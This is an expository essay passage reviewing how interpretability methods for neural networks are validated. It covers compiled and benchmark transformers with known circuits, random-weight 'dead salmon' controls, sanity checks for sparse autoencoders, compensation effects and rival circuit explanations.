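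Even a program's binary doesn't fully determine its source code. The 6502 has an instruction that moves every bit in a byte one place to the left. A programmer might use it to double a number, as long as the result fits in a byte, or to bring a certain bit into position, and the instruction is the same in both cases. Someone who reverse engineers a program can therefore describe it correctly and usefully in a way its author wouldn't recognise, so a network could also have a good description even though it had no author.

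It is harder to tell whether a network has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well, and centuries of instruction books haven't come close. A few rules help a little, but a huge number of others still matter. Lillicrap and Kording expect a network with broad abilities to be more like Go. They also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Printed at 400 to a page, these would fill 250 pages, and nobody would understand the network after reading them.

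If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a neural network may have no explanation short enough to fit in a textbook. The 6502 has one, although the neuroscience methods failed to find it. Their reason is that the world is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and a network that knows as much has to store these facts somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend that neuroscientists study how a brain learns, since the rules of learning may be simple even if the results are not.

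But an explanation of how something works doesn't need to include all the information it stores. Engineers can explain the 6502 without listing the instructions in Donkey Kong, and a researcher might explain how a network looks up a fact about balloons without listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording ask for more, because they want a description complete enough to build a working system from. They could reasonably reply that an Atari game comes on a separate cartridge, while a network may mix its procedures and facts in the same weights, so we can't assume the two can be separated cleanly.

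Some trained networks evidently do contain compact procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to handle new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a shorter rule. This supports the hope that training can produce procedures worth recovering, but it doesn't show how much of a large language model consists of them.

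The lack of a designer also weakens the argument from the chip. Jonas and Kording judged their results by how closely they matched the designers' hierarchy. A network has no such hierarchy, so an analysis of it can't fail for that reason. And unlike a general-purpose chip, a network adapts to its data during training, so a researcher who looks for a part that responds to cars may well find one.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) responds to pessimism about reverse engineering neural networks by comparing the task to biology. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection favors designs that people can read, yet biologists learned enough about cells, genes and brains to intervene in them. The paper predicts that people can fully reverse engineer neural networks with comparable effort. It also concedes that most work had dealt with small models, while the leading ones were growing much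 faster. Lazebnik would accept only part of the comparison, since he doubted that biologists understood the processes they studied.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are unusually open about how much depends on their central assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of neural networks. The alternative is that networks rely on "alien concepts", which matter to what a network does but can't be explained to a person. They offer no argument for the principle and leave it to others to prove or refute. If even the weaker form is false, they think researchers should consider changing direction.

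However, they propose a way to judge an explanation without a designer's description. The explanation should predict what happens at each layer of the network, as well as the output. Suppose a network has learned to add. One researcher claims that it works from right to left and carries digits, and another claims that it has memorised the answers. Both explanations predict the same sums, but only the first predicts that something in the middle of the network will change when a carry occurs. If nothing changes, the first explanation is wrong, even if it predicts every sum correctly. The same test was possible on the 6502, because the recordings included every carry, but a researcher would first have had to propose that the chip was carrying digits.

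## Tests of interpretability methods where the answer is known

Researchers can check an explanation of the 6502 against the chip's known design. An ordinary neural network has no such design, but researchers can write a program first and then make a network that carries it out. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that does this for transformers. They compare earlier interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without looking through it at a familiar object.

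### A program turned into a network

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of layer alternate in adding to these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Tracr translates programs into transformers from RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to these two kinds of layer.

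One of its example programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to that position. For the input "xacx", it gives:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

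Tracr first graphs the program's operations and works out which values each can take. It then turns each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers, assembles the model and writes out the weights. It gives every quantity in the program its own place in the lists of numbers. In this model each list has 14 numbers, of which twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An MLP writes the mark. An attention head, the unit that makes up attention layers, then gives equal weight to every token so far, so at the fourth position it computes ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = ½. The model's other two layers do nothing.

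This is a complete explanation, and a method for finding circuits should pick out that MLP and that head. But the network doesn't look much like one that learned from data. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and that it never packs several features into the same few numbers, which trained networks seem to do.

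Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the lists into fewer numbers. The model above still worked with six numbers instead of 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers still got nearly every answer right, but it no longer worked quite as the program did, so the program was no longer an exact answer key. The original model had a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one apparently recorded the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, since nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

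### Circuit-finding methods on known circuits

Gupta and colleagues instead train a transformer to follow a circuit they have chosen. *InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers made this way, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The training relies on replacing a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose a certain MLP should hold the marks in the program above. The researchers run the network on "xacx" but swap in that MLP's activity on "aacx", where the marks are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the MLP really holds the marks, the final answer should change from 1/2 to 1/4, and training penalises the network for any other result. Training also penalises the network if its answer changes when the researchers swap the activity of a part outside the circuit, since such parts could otherwise help compute the answer.

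The resulting weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

ACDC, which intervenes on a network's connections to see which ones matter, clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. Edge Attribution Patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients,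 did poorly, but a refined version did not differ significantly from ACDC.

This partly answers the chip study, because researchers now have a test that separates better methods from worse ones. But the score only measures how well a method identifies which connections belong to the circuit. A network that calculates the fraction of tokens that are x and one that calculates the fraction that are *not* x could use the same MLP and the same head. A method could score perfectly on both without showing a researcher which network was which. The chip study's map of influences between transistors had a similar limitation.

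The ranking of methods may also depend on how Gupta and colleagues made the models. Subnetwork Probing and Edge Attribution Patching both use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them until every swap gave the correct output. They argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results on the most advanced ones. This is Lazebnik's argument from simple systems to complex ones, and it has the same weakness. If small gradients are peculiar to these models, a method could fail here and still work on a network trained in the usual way.

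The circuits treated as the known answers may not be entirely correct. When Gupta and colleagues set the parts outside the circuit to their average activity, the output didn't change, but it did when they set those parts to zero. This could instead mean that zeroing is an unreliable way to disable a part, as many researchers believe.

Each of these models also carries out only one small algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes one reason to expect lessons from toy models to apply to larger ones, the "universality hypothesis" that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Even if a circuit from a small network does appear in a large one, a method that finds it in the small network could miss it among billions of other weights.

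### Larger models

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), tested methods under more realistic conditions. It compared them on four ordinary language models, the largest with eight billion weights, and on one model trained to contain a known circuit. The tasks were arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which the model should complete with "Anna".

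Nobody knows the correct circuits in the four ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit preserves:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m is how strongly the model's output favors one answer over another. N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit disabled, and ∅ is the network with everything disabled. If m is 4 for N, 3 for C and 0 for ∅, then f is 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out a part that hinders the task, like the harmful input in the network that played Space Invaders. The benchmark therefore has two scores, one that is higher for circuits that do the task better and one that counts any difference from f = 1 as an error. Both combine results for circuits of many sizes, from a thousandth of the connections to all of them.

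A good score on an ordinary model shows that the circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour under this kind of intervention, but the circuit could still differ from a designer's diagram, if one existed.

The benchmark also tests whether a method can find where a network holds a particular quantity, as someone might look for the carry in an adder. The best method was distributed alignment search, in which a researcher proposes a quantity and the method searches for a pattern of activity that behaves as the proposal predicts when swapped between inputs. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons, which is disappointing, although distributed alignment search had the advantage of learning from examples of the quantity. The success of a method that starts from a researcher's proposal fits Jonas and Kording's case for better theory.

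Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. A later competition on the same benchmark produced further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods, or filtering out components whose effects were unstable, helped researchers find circuits. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the search for quantities.

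That last improvement needs checking, because a flexible enough search may find a quantity that the network doesn't use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that such a search can score highly on swaps even when the network doesn't follow the proposed procedure. It also reports that methods of this kind can produce explanations for networks with random weights.

### The dead salmon

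The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment by Bennett and colleagues. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared related to the task.

The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. If a scan has 1,000 volumes and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look active even if none are. One remedy is to require much stronger evidence for each volume. If each test has only a 0.005 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 tests is at most 5 per cent.

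Schilling, Sedley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception*, discuss the salmon directly after the chip, but the two experiments test for opposite mistakes. The analyses of the chip missed an adder that was there, while the analysis of the dead salmon found activity in a brain that had none. A researcher needs both tests, because a method that never reports anything would pass the salmon test, and one that labels every part as important would never miss the adder. Jonas and Kording did not include a test for false findings like the one with the salmon.

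For a neural network, the natural counterpart is a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of this kind on BERT, a language model. The researchers left its weights at their random starting values and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activity correlated significantly, at the usual 5 per cent level, with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activity also predicted the sentiment with some success.

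The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive correction. The problem with the probe is harder to fix. A network with random weights still preserves some information about the words in a sentence, so a review that contains "awful" produces different activity from one that doesn't. The probe can learn this difference even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

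Showing that a probe beats chance is therefore not enough. Suppose a probe scores 80 per cent on a trained network and 65 per cent on random ones, where guessing would score 50. Training then accounts for only 15 of the 30 points above chance. The comparison can take fairly little compute. If the trained network does no better than random ones on average, the chance that it outscores all of 20 random copies is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

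### Sparse autoencoders without a trained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of each model with random weights.

Heap and colleagues then used a common automatic test of whether features make sense. A language model reads pieces of text that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. Given only this explanation, a language model then judges whether the tokens marked in other pieces of text are the ones that activate the feature. They tested 100 features from each autoencoder.

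In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word was never represented by the same numbers twice. Features from this version scored close to chance. The difference suggests why the random networks did so well. In most of them, the word "dog" always enters as the same numbers, and random weights turn these into the same pattern whenever the word starts a text. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and "responds to the word dog" explains it accurately even though training did not produce it.

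Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In the random models it tended to stay lower.

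The experiment therefore discredits the score more than the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. In the smallest models, the score separated trained from random versions fairly well, and other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. The experiment still supports the chip study's main warning, because a list of features with sensible explanations is as weak a sign of understanding as a neat tuning curve on a transistor.

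Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also tested autoencoders on data where the answer was known. They generated artificial activity by adding together about 20 patterns at a time from a known set of 3,200. Each pattern was a list of 100 numbers. These data fit the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly, so a mismatch between method and system can't explain a failure, though it might for the 6502.

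When all the patterns were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features instead of the number for each input. It recovered only three of the 3,200 patterns, yet explained about two thirds of the variation in the data. Since TopK succeeded, BatchTopK's failure was probably not caused by the data.

In a more realistic version, the most common patterns appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the patterns and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Training is designed to reduce the total squared error, and a rare pattern contributes very little to it, much like a signal in a single transistor on the chip.

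Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some of the parts at random values or kept them close to those values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic explanation of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
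| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The autoencoders were only partly random, so they could still learn. In one version, each pattern in the dictionary could move away from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that point stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A pattern that starts at right angles to a real feature, with a similarity of 0, can then reach a similarity of 0.6, so such a dictionary may have learned a good deal. In the stricter versions, half of the autoencoder was still free to adapt to the random half.

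The last row is still uncomfortable for interpretability researchers, who often treat a successful intervention as the best evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of the four tests can show that a set of features is meaningful. Their work with artificial data suggests a better test of a new design, which is whether it recovers patterns that researchers put in the data.

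### Networks that make up for damage

Like brains, and unlike the 6502, trained networks can compensate for damage. They can do this during an ablation even though their weights stay fixed, because later units respond to the output of earlier units and so may respond when some of that output is missing.

A network with two units shows how an ablation can fail to change behaviour. Unit A outputs 1, unit B outputs 1 minus A's activity, and the network adds the two. Normally A is 1 and B is 0, so the total is 1. If a researcher removes A, B rises to 1 and the total stays the same. Removing B alone changes nothing either. B is inactive in recordings of the intact network, and single ablations suggest that neither unit matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this kind of compensation can hide the effects of ablations, citing 2023 work on real networks by McGrath and colleagues,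 who called it the "hydra effect".

This complicates some of the evidence against selective units. The "sentiment neuron" that Leavitt and Morcos discuss seemed unimportant because the network still detected sentiment without it. But that could happen either because the network never relied on the neuron or because other units took over. Leavitt and Morcos's own experiment avoids this ambiguity because they didn't remove any units.

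Lesioning the chip made ordinary transistors look specific to one game. Compensation causes the opposite error, making a part look less important than it normally is. Researchers can often detect compensation in a network because they can record every later unit during the ablation. In the example, B jumps from 0 to 1 when A is removed. Researchers can also remove A and B together, as in multi-element lesioning, and see the total fall to 0. Neuroscientists can seldom record or remove parts of a brain so completely.

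### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may also pass the same tests when a network has spare routes to the same output. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One route checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and gives 1 if either is true. The network contains both routes and outputs 1 if at least one of them gives 1.

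A researcher who disables everything except the "at least one, but not both" route will find that the network still gets all four cases right. Disabling anything more causes errors, so the circuit seems sufficient and as small as possible. A colleague who starts with the other route will get equally good results and may publish a different account of how the network works.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible explanations in exhaustive studies of toy networks, including random ones. Many circuits were incompatible with one another even when they reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts. The paper calls this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. It describes this as a deeper problem than the one in the dead salmon study, because correcting for the number of tests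 doesn't remove it.

The toy networks strengthen the chip study's warning. The methods failed to produce a good explanation of the 6502, but a method applied to a network can produce an explanation that passes every test and still miss another that is equally good. Jonas and Kording knew which explanation to look for, whereas a researcher who finds one good circuit in a trained network may not look for others.

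More targeted interventions can help. In the example, the output should be 0 when both inputs are 0. Forcing either the "at least one" unit or the "A without B" unit to 1 changes the output to 1. Both routes are therefore connected to the output and working, so the correct description includes both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that swaps between inputs distinguish rival explanations better than ablations do, but warns that incompatible explanations can each score well on swaps too. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

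Under this advice, researchers can still claim that a network follows one particular algorithm, but they need evidence that rules out the alternatives. It is still unclear how often large networks have such rival explanations, because only very small networks can be searched exhaustively. A larger network has many more candidate circuits, which probably makes the problem worse, but it also does many more things on which two rival explanations could disagree.
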